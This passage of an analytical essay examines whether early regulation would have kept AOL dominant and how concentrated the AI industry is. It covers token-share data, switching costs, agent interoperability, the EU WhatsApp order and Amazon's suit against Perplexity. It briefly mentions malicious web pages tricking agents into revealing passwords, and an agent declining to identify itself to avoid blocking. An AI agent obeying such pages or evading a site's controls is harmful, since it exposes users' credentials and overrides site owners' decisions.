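Prior approval is the most worrying feature. It can keep a newcomer out altogether, and it gives established firms a hearing where they can object, as AT&T did with MCI. Its effect depends on how seriously officials apply it. The French administration made money from every service it admitted and tolerated sham newspapers, while the American airline board admitted nobody for more than thirty years.

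Fixed costs hurt newcomers less when they can split them. A small website can now rent a consent tool instead of hiring a lawyer and a programmer to build one, so thousands of customers share the cost of building it. The cost still matters for products that earn little or nothing, like the ACLU's website.

An exemption for small firms removes that problem at the start, and some AI laws now include one. It works less well when customers bear the legal risk, because a website that fears a fine will prefer a well-known vendor even if the law exempts smaller ones. The exemption can also discourage firms from growing past its size limit.

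A duty to connect rivals helps newcomers most where the leader's strength comes from its number of users. Without such a duty, a rule that raises every network's costs equally can still leave the largest one further ahead, because a rival that loses a few users becomes less useful to those who remain. The terms of the duty matter as much as its existence. AT&T had to connect some companies from 1913, but the terms left out local rivals, and it faced no serious long-distance competitor for half a century.

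Five cases are too few to separate the effects of each feature, especially since AT&T's regulation had nearly all the harmful features at once. But they are evidence against the idea that any early rule will protect the leader. The rules that entrenched firms for long periods controlled who could enter the market. Rules that only raised costs had weaker effects, which for website vendors mostly disappeared within a year.

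## Would stricter rules have kept AOL dominant?

The argument that stricter rules would have kept AOL dominant is that they would have burdened its competitors more. Suppose that in the early 1990s the federal government had required everyone who published or sold connections online to check ages, get a licence or pay by the minute. AOL had a payment method on file for every member and could afford lawyers. Most websites and small ISPs had neither advantage. The web would have stayed small, AOL's members would have had little reason to look beyond AOL, and the company would have become the leader and stayed there.

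That argument depends on six premises:

1. The rules would have come early, before the web was well established.
2. They would have cost open publishers more than closed services.
3. They would have survived in court.
4. American authorities could have enforced them against foreign sites.
5. AOL would not have opened to the internet anyway.
6. Broadband would not have displaced AOL.

### How scholars judge a "what if"

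Many historians distrust counterfactual arguments. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) cites A. J. P. Taylor's view that historians should never speculate about what did not happen. Lebow, a political scientist, answers that ordinary history is full of such speculation. Anyone who writes that the free web made the closed services open up is also claiming that they would have stayed closed longer without it.

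Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments in their 1996 book *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. An argument should name one change and one result. The steps between them should be consistent with each other and with the change. The change should alter as little well-established history as possible, which scholars call the minimal-rewrite rule. The steps should fit accepted theory and known statistical patterns, and their implications should be testable against other evidence.

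The minimal-rewrite rule matters most for AOL. Lebow explains that Max Weber favoured the rule because the more we disturb people's goals and circumstances, the less we can predict their behaviour. We know how Steve Case behaved when the web was growing and ISPs were selling unlimited time, but nobody knows how he would have behaved as the holder of a federal licence.

A small change to history may require other, unlikely changes, so counting the changes isn't enough. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death. Lebow objects that towns would have had to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and would have needed the power to stop merchants travelling. A hypothetical 1993 law to restrain the web has the same problem, because its sponsors would have had to know that a network of 130 websites was worth restraining.

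How a change comes about also affects what follows. The University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), a commentary on the six tests, gives the example of a breakfast without oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there is still bread. Likewise, the effect of a small web on AOL would have depended on why the web was small. If CERN had charged for its software, AOL would have faced a weaker competitor and no new restrictions, but if regulators had required online services to have licences, AOL would have needed one too.

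Lebow also repeats a well-known objection to the economist Robert Fogel, who argued that America would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because someone would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars would have built railways. By the same reasoning, an FCC alert enough to license websites in 1993 would probably have monitored AOL too, as the real FCC did in 2001.

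### Testing the premises

To keep AOL closed, stricter rules would have had to take effect before about November 1994, when AOL bought a browser company. Senator Exon had proposed his first indecency bill by then, but the Communications Decency Act became law only in February 1996, when AOL had about five million members and already offered them the web. The FCC was even less likely to act in time. Licensing in 1993 would have reversed more than twenty years of policy, since the agency had chosen to "quarantine" data processing from telephone regulation, as *The Network Utility* (Werbach, 2011) puts it.

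The premise about costs has the best support, at least for rules about content, since age checks would have burdened free sites most. But Judge Dalzell's 1996 opinion (University of Oregon copy) gave AOL reason to worry too. If AOL opened a chat room on women's reproductive health, a court might have treated the conversation as partly AOL's own speech, and AOL might have closed such rooms to protect itself. A charge on telephone minutes would have applied to open and closed services alike.

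Content rules did badly in court. After losing in the Supreme Court in 1997, Congress passed the narrower Child Online Protection Act, and publishers sued in October 1998. A federal judge blocked that law too, in an injunction posted by the ACLU. The best argument that content rules could have survived comes from broadcasting. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FCC could act against a radio station for airing a comedian's seven banned words. But in 1997 the Court declined to treat the internet the same way, because broadcasting had a long history of regulation, used scarce frequencies and reached into homes uninvited. Courts would have been much more likely to uphold telephone-style economic rules, which they had accepted for decades.

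The weakest premise is that the law could have been enforced abroad. At least 40% of the computers on the internet were outside the United States, according to the Citizens Internet Empowerment Coalition's Supreme Court brief, and Dalzell pointed out that people in Amsterdam had little reason to obey an American law. Prosecutors could have pursued American publishers wherever they kept their servers, so the ACLU could not have avoided prosecution by renting a server in the Netherlands. But Americans could still have read foreign sites, and the Act did not require ISPs to block them.

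Whether AOL would have stayed closed depends on how much the rules limited the web's value. In the earlier household example, a closed AOL's lead over an ISP was $14 minus the value of the web, and an open AOL's lead fell to $8 once its publishers had moved to the web. A company that foresaw this would have stayed closed only while the web was worth less than $6 to the household, and strict enough rules might have kept its value below that.

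AOL's dominance also depended on what its competitors did. Prodigy let its members view web pages in 1994, before AOL did. According to PBS NewsHour's *Ken Auletta on the Effect of New Telecommunications Act* (1996), AT&T announced an internet offer for its telephone customers in February 1996, MCI soon matched it, and Sprint was preparing to follow. The telephone companies could have complied with almost any rule, so strict rules might have produced an internet run by them, which would not have helped AOL.

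Broadband would have come whatever Congress decided about indecency, because cable companies owned the wires and a rule about websites would not have stopped them selling faster connections. A web with less on it would have given households less reason to pay for speed, so AOL might have kept its members for a few more years. Lebow warns more generally that later events can return history to its old course. For example, the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think Spain could have conquered England in 1588 with better luck, but that the English would have thrown the Spanish out fairly soon.

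### How likely all six are together

Suppose each premise is 70% likely. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all six are true is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

If six independent premises are each 70% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 12%. At 80% each, the chance is 26%, and each premise must be about 89% likely before it reaches half. Lebow illustrates the problem with a deliberately silly story in which Mozart lives to 65, romanticism never takes hold, nationalism stays mild and Europe avoids both world wars. With five steps at 50% each, the story has a 3% chance of being true.

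These six premises are not independent, though. A long history of regulation was one reason why broadcasters had less protection in court, so early rules might have made later ones easier to defend. Rules that kept the web poor would also have given AOL less reason to open. Or one event could have made several premises likelier at once, such as a national scare about children online in 1993 that moved Congress, judges and foreign governments. Say there was an even chance of such a scare, and that each premise would have been 90% likely with it and 50% likely without it. Each premise is still 70% likely overall, but the chance of all six more than doubles:

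0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.27

Other premises make each other less likely. The earlier the rules came, the less likely AOL was to be the company they protected. Telephone charges high enough to end unlimited ISP plans would have made a flat-priced cable connection more attractive. If six premises are each 70% likely, the probability that all six are true can be anywhere from 0% to 70%, depending on how they are linked.

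For some of these conditions, 70% is also generous. If enforcement abroad and survival in court were each 20% likely, which seems closer for a rule about content, and the other four conditions stayed at 70%, multiplying the six probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1%. Such low odds don't mean that the open internet was bound to win, because, as Lebow points out, any detailed alternative is improbable when many different things could have happened.

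### AOL, another closed service, or a slower web

People draw three conclusions from the story. One is that AOL itself would have survived as the leader. Another is that some closed service would have led, whether AOL, CompuServe, Prodigy or MSN. The most modest is that the open web would have grown more slowly. Lebow asks anyone making such an argument to specify whether they mean one particular world, a group of similar worlds, or simply a world that differs from ours. The three conclusions match these options in order.

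The claim that stricter rules would have kept AOL dominant depends on all six premises, while the claim that they would have slowed the web's development depends only on the first three. If those three are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 34%. Evidence that a rule would have hurt small websites is therefore good evidence that it would have slowed the web's development, but weak evidence that it would have kept AOL dominant.

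Which company stricter rules would have protected depends on when they took effect. A freeze in June 1993 would have favoured Prodigy and CompuServe, which were each several times AOL's size. An agency that had to approve new features or offers could also have delayed the free discs and chat rooms that later put AOL ahead. A freeze in June 1997 would have suited AOL much better, but by then it was selling access to the web.

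### Three alternative histories

All nine Supreme Court justices, including the two who disagreed with part of the ruling, rejected the Communications Decency Act's ban on displaying indecent material wherever a minor might see it. That ban was the part of the law that mattered most to websites, and five justices would have had to change their minds to uphold it. The ruling also came after AOL had adopted both the web and a flat price. Upholding the Act would have hurt free sites and forced AOL to police its chat rooms harder, but it would not have rebuilt the closed services.

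Jack Shafer's satire for *Slate* imagines licensing that starts in 1993. As The Kurzweil Library's *If the FCC Had Regulated the Internet* (2010) summarizes it, idle FCC officials discover online services in January 1993. They decide that consumers are harmed because the services can't work together, and they give the companies a year to submit plans for one shared technology. When AOL and Delphi add internet access late that year, the agency orders them to remove it until its laboratories approve it. Hot Air's *If the FCC had regulated the Internet from the beginning …* (2010) presented the piece as a warning about net neutrality, the policy of making ISPs treat all traffic alike.

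In Shafer's satire, the FCC imposes two rules with opposite effects. Requiring approval before launch keeps newcomers out, while ordering services to work together weakens the largest network. Tetlock and Belkin's demand for a single change should prevent this confusion. AOL also doesn't do especially well in the satire, where the winner in the 1996 episode is Microsoft, whose biggest shareholders are raising money for President Clinton's re-election.

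A simpler version, in which existing services continue and new ones must wait for a licence, is the most likely of the three histories to leave a closed service dominant, but it also departs furthest from what happened. The same kind of rule long protected AT&T from competitors. The University of Turku's commentary defends such far-fetched cases because, if changing one thing would have changed another, we learn something about causes however unlikely the change was. That seems right. Imagining licensing in 1993 helps us see which kind of rule to worry about, though hardly what nearly happened.

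Of the stricter rules, per-minute charges on data calls depart least from actual history, because the FCC proposed them in 1987. They would have ended unlimited ISP plans, so AOL could have kept billing by the hour. But AOL would have owed the same charge as any ISP. At the Baby Bells' figure of 3 cents a minute, that would have been $1.80 an hour, or 61% of AOL's old hourly fee. The charge would have added up faster for AOL's chat users, who stayed online for hours, than for web users, who could load a page, hang up and read it.

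Britain offers a rough check, because callers there paid by the minute. People went online less, as the argument implies, but no closed service became dominant. Freeserve, an ISP that the electronics retailer Dixons launched in 1998, charged no subscription and made its money largely from a share of the call charges. Within months it had passed AOL to become Britain's largest provider. In America, the charge might also have sped up the move to broadband. An unlimited dial-up plan would have cost an average user about $60 a month with the charge included, when cable access cost roughly $40.

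| Alternative history | What has to change | Open web | A closed service leads | AOL leads in the mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act upheld, 1997 | Five justices' votes | Slower, mainly for free sites | Unlikely, since the services had already opened | Unlikely |
| Licensing from 1993 | Two decades of FCC policy | Much slower | Plausible for some years | Unlikely, since CompuServe and Prodigy started ahead |
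| Per-minute charges from 1988 | One FCC decision | Slower, as in Britain | Unlikely | Unlikely, and cable becomes a better deal |

Supporters of regulation have their own satire, Community Networks' *The Internet That Might Have Been*, a mock book review from a world in which the federal rules, subsidies and non-discrimination protections behind the internet never existed. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce the counterfactuals that suited it. Here the two satires can both be right, because Shafer adds rules to online services while Community Networks removes them from the networks those services run on.

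### Would early rules have restrained the platforms after AOL?

Nicholas Carr, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the mistake of the 1990s was to make too few rules. *Who can save us from social media?* (Carr, 2025), an excerpt from his book *Superbloom*, lists what the country could have done while the internet was becoming commercial. It could have extended the old secrecy of letters to online messages, held internet companies to broadcasters' public-interest standard, made them legally responsible for what they transmitted, and kept a legal line between private and public communication. Carr borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's idea that a technical system gains "momentum". The public can shape it early on, but later too many people have arranged their lives around it. Carr concludes that it is now too late.

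The privacy part is the most concrete. Carr's *How to Fix Social Media*, in The New Atlantis, explains that for most of the twentieth century telephone companies had to carry every call regardless of its contents, and a 1934 law barred them from disclosing what people said. Broadcasters, who spoke to everyone, answered to the public interest. The internet mixed private conversation with broadcasting. The Hedgehog Review's *Taking Tech to Task* quotes Carr's example of Gmail. Google announced when it introduced the service in 2004 that it would scan the contents of messages, a practice that an old-fashioned rule on letters would have forbidden.

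In The New Atlantis' *A response to “How to Fix Social Media” by Nicholas Carr*, the historian Paul Matzko criticises the broadcasting half of Carr's proposal. Radio regulators in the 1930s treated the public interest as the interest of the majority. They turned down stations that served immigrants or minorities, and the stations they listed as failing the standard included some run by unions, socialists, Black Americans and Jews. In the 1960s the Kennedy and Johnson administrations used a balanced-coverage rule against conservative radio hosts, and hundreds of station owners dropped them. Matzko asks what a partisan agency would have done in the 2010s with a vague duty to police misinformation online. On this evidence, public-interest licensing looks much like regulation by the FCC that Shafer describes, and it would probably have favoured large companies on good terms with the government.

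Truth on the Market's *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet* (2026) objects that wishes of this sort assume a better internet was available without describing it. That is a fair criticism of Carr's longer list, but not of an early ban on reading customers' mail, which is specific. The argument for such a ban also needs fewer premises than the AOL argument. The principle was already law for letters and telephone calls, so courts would have been familiar with it, and most of the companies the ban would have covered were American.

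An earlier privacy rule probably wouldn't have changed much about which companies led. Google stopped scanning Gmail messages to choose advertisements in 2017, and Gmail remained hugely popular. Facebook's strength came mostly from having everyone's friends on it, which a privacy rule would not change. Carr admits that Europe's privacy rules have barely changed social media, because few users opt out of personalised feeds they have come to enjoy. An earlier rule might have worked if habit explains this, but it would have failed even in 1996 if people simply like personalised feeds. Carr gives both explanations and does not separate them.

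Making companies responsible for everything they transmit would have hurt competition more, because it would have brought back the *Stratton Oakmont* problem for every new platform. Carr wrote in 2021 that a hands-off approach may have made sense in the web's early days. That concession fits poorly with the regrets in *Superbloom*.

Congress had one clear opportunity to restrain online advertising when it passed CAN-SPAM, the 2003 law on unsolicited e-mail. Coyne (2026) argues that the law treated online advertising like any other business and imposed no new requirements on it. Companies had complained that differing state rules were unworkable, a complaint Coyne thinks industries tend to make when state rules start to cost them money. A stronger law would probably have reduced tracking and junk mail without changing which companies led.

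An early access rule had a better chance of changing who led, because it would have acted directly on network effects. Brookings observes that companies that grew up on open networks later resisted rules for themselves. In AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), Mark Jamison concludes that the 1996 law did the most good where it removed legal barriers and the least where it tried to manage competition. A duty to connect rival networks is an attempt to manage competition, and the FCC's version did little to AOL. But that version covered only video messaging and ended six months before Facebook opened, and no American rule has since required Facebook to connect its users with those of its rivals.

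## How concentrated is AI, and how easily can users switch?

Switching costs and network effects tied members to AOL, because leaving meant losing their e-mail addresses and the people in its chat rooms. Similar ties hold AI companies' customers more strongly in some layers of the industry than in others. Chip makers supply the processors, and cloud companies rent out data centres full of them. Model developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many companies build assistants and apps on those models. A customer may have very few suppliers at one layer and dozens at another.

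### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for large models. Part of its strength comes from the software that programmers use to run those chips, because moving a program to another company's chips takes time and testing. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres.

Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a January speech at the European Parliament. The largest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The figure covers all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and file storage, so it is only a rough guide to who runs AI. Google also develops leading models, while Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

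Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how an early lead in computing can reinforce itself. More computing power makes better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. Competing model developers may also rent from the same cloud company or buy the same chips, so a customer choosing among ten models may depend on only two or three cloud and chip suppliers.

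### Where the 80% and 96% figures come from

Brookings also repeats a widely quoted finding that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Only the owner of a closed model, or a partner it licenses, can run it, while anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. The "80% and 96%" wording appears in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, a summary by Frank Nagle of MIT, one of the two researchers behind the finding.

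*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses daily data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach more than 500 models through one connection. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and developers pay by the token. Open models handled 20.67% of the tokens but earned 4.18% of the revenue. Most of the gap comes from price, since open models' tokens cost about 16% as much as closed ones. If closed tokens cost $1 each, 79 of them would cost $79 and 21 open ones would cost $3.36, or 4% of the total.

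OpenRouter carries just under 1% of spending on this kind of access. The data exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run on their own machines. Those self-run models must be open, so excluding them understates the use of open models. But Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, which would overstate it.

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The median estimate was 70.6% of customers' bills, or $24.8 billion for 2025 when applied to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion. This assumes that test scores capture what customers want, but Nagle and Yue warn that they may miss safety, style or reliability.

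Brookings attributes the closed models' lead to their owners locking in developers, but the study doesn't show this. It lists ten possible reasons, including switching costs, legal protection, security worries and not noticing a better offer, and tests none of them. OpenRouter is also poorly suited to measuring lock-in, since developers there can change models without setting up a new account or connection. Even so, most customers kept paying for closed models. Some had probably tuned their instructions to one model, which is a switching cost, but many may have thought the closed models were better.

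### What has changed since 2025

The usage figure is out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, reports that by early June 2026 open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be matched to a named model. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) gives monthly figures from a similar routing service that Vercel, a web-hosting company, sells to businesses. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) adds a daily record from the same service in August.

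| Service | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| OpenRouter | one week, about June 2026 | 69% | no figure |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | 22 August 2026 | 62% | no figure |

The rows cover different customers and use slightly different definitions, so the trend within Vercel's figures is more reliable than any comparison between the two services. Vercel's monthly figures include only four open-weight developers, all Chinese, and are calculated at each developer's published rate, ignoring discounts.

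Spending has moved much less than usage. Anthropic took 65.1% of the money spent on Vercel's service in July for 30% of the tokens, and its share of spending was above 60% in every month measured. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's $2.7 million in one week of September 2025 was about 62% of the revenue of the ten largest developers. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the sum of the squares of each firm's share, the measure used earlier, is above 0.18. July's tokens come to about 0.18 to 0.20. For spending, Anthropic's share alone brings the figure to at least 0.42.

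Neither service's users are typical of all buyers. Ramp, a firm that handles companies' expenses, tracks what its customers spend on tokens and subscriptions. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) used Ramp's August data to report that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated purchases by American businesses, with a minor shift towards Chinese open models.

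The leader by volume has changed quickly. Google had nearly 40% of the tokens on Vercel's service in April and 11% in July, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from under 1% to a quarter. In July, Google also overtook OpenAI in images, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, overtook xAI in video. Models added to the service in the previous six months handled 81% of July's tokens.

Open models take some months to match the best closed ones. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Nagle and Yue found that the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. The gap has not kept shrinking at that rate. *Inference is Accelerating*, an August 2026 report from the investment firm Activant Capital, put the leading open model, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, roughly where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had been six months earlier.

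The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. But customers do not keep buying models of the same ability. The average price Vercel's customers paid per token rose by almost 20% in May, when many of them were buying better models. It fell by 13.6% in July because customers chose cheaper models. Had they kept June's mix of models, the average would have been about the same as in June.

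A company that leads in quality can hold its price while older AI capabilities become nearly free. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average price of other companies' tokens in July, up from 3.4 times in June. Anthropic has to stay ahead to keep charging that much, because an open model may match its current product within months.

### How developers switch

Large customers spread their work across many models. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that most apps with at least a million requests used 11 or more models, while most of the smallest apps used one. The owner of a large app can pay engineers to compare models and send each task to the cheapest one that can do it. A small app might use only one model because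 switching is hard, or because its owner has never had a reason to look for another.

Developers also change their mix of models often. Vercel looked at thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four moved at least a tenth of their usage between models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Vercel sells easy switching with no lock-in, so it has an interest in these numbers. Changing the model on its service does take only one line of code, but checking that an app still works afterwards can take much longer.

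Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable on the service for three weeks because of export controls, which gave a rough test of user loyalty. After it came back on 1 July, its daily volume soon returned to almost exactly the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Many of the earlier users had probably found substitutes, though some may only have been trying the model out before it disappeared.

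Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter data from before these services grew so large. In three case studies of new releases, use of the new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. Some of that use was new rather than taken from rival models. Four popular apps it examined each used a mix of models, including for the same kind of work, such as coding.

One cost of switching providers is easy to measure. A provider can cache the earlier part of a conversation, keeping a copy it has already processed, and charge much less to read it again. A new provider has no such copy. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that did not, with twenty rounds at each of three lengths.

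| Length of the history | Cost of moving, compared with staying | Cost of moving, compared with resending it to the old provider |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% more | 46.8% less |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% more | 44.3% less |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% more | 44.2% less |

The higher cost in the middle column comes from losing a discount that the old provider offers only while it holds the copy. At 200,000 tokens, the first message to the new provider costs about 26 times as much as it would at the old provider's discounted rate, but the new provider charges less than the old one would for the same unprocessed history.

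The customer also pays the extra cost only once per conversation. Suppose rereading a stored history costs 1 cent a message with the old provider and half a cent with the new one, and the first message after the move costs 26 cents. The move pays for itself after about 50 more messages. A customer who waits until the conversation ends and starts the next one with the new provider pays nothing extra.

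### How people use assistants

Consumers use several assistants too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people about AI chat services. The 170 active users who gave complete answers used 2.83 services on average, and 17.6% used only one. In 1995, by contrast, the Times Mirror Center found that 18% of subscribers to the closed online services had signed up with more than one. But a second AOL-type account cost about $10 a month, while most AI companies offer a free version of their assistant.

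The survey asked about use over the past six months, so someone who tried a rival once or twice could look the same as someone who used both every day. Some people who reported using more than one service were probably comparing them before choosing. Among the 45 Claude users, those who used more models at once tended to be less satisfied with Claude. Fourteen of the 45 had switched to Claude from another service, and 8 of the 19 users of the French assistant Mistral had switched to Mistral from another service. People who went on to try other services had usually started with ChatGPT. These groups are far too small to estimate market shares.

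Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of everyday use of several models, used different assistants for different tasks. One used a fast version of Google's Gemini for trivial questions to save money. Another pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini to look for supporting evidence, then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was right. But one participant would not switch from Gemini for questions about hobbies, because it already had information about their love of birds and they would have to start over with a new assistant.

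Most people don't use an AI assistant to talk to one another, so they can leave without persuading their friends to come too. They avoid the coordination problem that kept some members in AOL's chat rooms. An AI assistant instead accumulates the user's own history.

### What could hold customers in place

Stored memory may increasingly discourage users from switching as assistants remember more. A person who has spent two years telling one assistant about their work, health and family would have to explain a lot again to switch to a slightly better one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history first among switching costs, which it calls real but not insurmountable when the difference in price or performance is large enough.

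In its other two examples, companies connect coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test software with little supervision, to their own systems and give them permissions. The companies also set up passwords and access rules for the outside tools those agents use. Changing the underlying model is easy compared with redoing this setup.

Apps also depend on a model's application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which other software uses it. Brookings says OpenAI's changes to its GPT-3.5 interface forced hundreds of apps into costly migrations. An API's owner can force such migrations whenever it chooses, which gives it power over developers. Using that power can backfire, because once developers have to rewrite and test their apps anyway, moving to a competitor takes little extra work.

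Companies can bundle an AI assistant with products people already have. Google can put Gemini on Android phones and Microsoft can put Copilot in Office, while the maker of an independent assistant has to persuade people to install it. Marciniak adds that a company that owns the cloud, the model and the office software can use what it learns from one to improve the others. Prominent placement may not be enough to make a product dominant, since MSN had its own icon on the Windows desktop in the 1990s and was still much smaller than AOL. But users in 1996 had to pay separately for MSN, whereas a bundled assistant may cost nothing extra and be good enough.

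Long cloud contracts could matter most for large companies. Cloud companies often give discounts to customers that commit to spending a certain amount. Suppose a company has promised to spend $1 million a year with one cloud, and a rival offers the same AI work for $700,000. Moving would save the company $300,000 if it were free to leave. If it must pay the $1 million regardless and has no other use for the computing, moving costs it an extra $700,000. Such a contract ties the customer to the models that cloud sells, though the large clouds sell models from several developers.

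### What could let customers leave

Some AI companies let users download their conversations, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Europe's data protection law gives people a right to obtain personal data in a common, machine-readable format. A file of old chats is more portable than an AOL address was because it is mostly plain text, which a rival assistant can read without any agreement between the two companies. The file may not include everything the old assistant inferred about the user.

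Shared protocols could make it easier for companies to move their tools between AI systems. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI systems to outside data and software. Google followed with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. A firm that has built an MCP connection to its customer database can reuse it with any assistant that supports MCP, though it has to set up permissions again.

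Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that AI agents will make interoperability cheap and hard for platform owners to prevent. An agent can read the documentation for two APIs and write the code that translates between them, work that used to take engineers weeks. If a platform offers no API, the agent can use its website by reading the page, clicking buttons and filling in forms. They call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through AI.

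Their main evidence is WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. These scores are better evidence that agents can use websites than that they will end lock-in. An agent that posts to two social networks for someone, much as Trillian did for messaging, still needs an account on each, so both networks keep their users.

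Marro and Torr list several problems themselves. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords, and people supervising an automated system tend to notice its failures late. An agent might match two databases incorrectly and corrupt records without anyone realising. Code that nobody has reviewed can break when a website changes. Platforms could also lose advertising income or face heavy automated traffic, and some already fight back. For example, the internet company Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages.

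Marro and Torr also accept that lock-in could move to the agents. If most people shopped, booked and searched through one company's agent, that company could demand payment from sellers or favour its partners. They recommend open-source agents, permission documents that tell an agent what it may do, and independent control of MCP and A2A, each of which began inside one company. They think the benefits are worth these risks. Some critics would prefer laws that require platforms to open their APIs. Marro and Torr agree that technical methods need legal support, but they expect legislation to arrive late.

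### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Meta's limits on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp have become the main European test of whether the owner of a large messaging network must let in other companies' AI. Meta first banned other general AI assistants from the business version of WhatsApp, leaving only its own, and then offered to readmit them for a fee. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, objected to both policies.

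On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it continued its investigation. As The Straits Times (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, Meta had five working days to comply. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for breaking it, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that Meta's fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" and that damage could happen quickly in such a young market.

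Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. That is a fair point about who gains, since OpenAI already has the best-known assistant. But the order also helps small developers, who have fewer other ways to reach users.

By October the Commission had published its full decision. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access. The investigation has no deadline.

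The Commission acted on a prediction about a new market, as the FCC did with AOL's video messaging, but the Commission restored access that rivals had already been using. Rivals can also reach people through their own apps and websites, so losing WhatsApp would not shut them out of the market altogether.

### Amazon and outside shopping agents

In the United States, the argument over access has gone to court. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the assistant. In November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

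Amazon complained that Perplexity's assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to label it in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

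On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused its own. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain that the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

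The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user accesses the site, using the assistant as a tool. The court also thought the order would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back new technology. According to Retail Insight Network, it limited its ruling to the evidence before it, so an agent that acted with less direction from its user might be treated differently.

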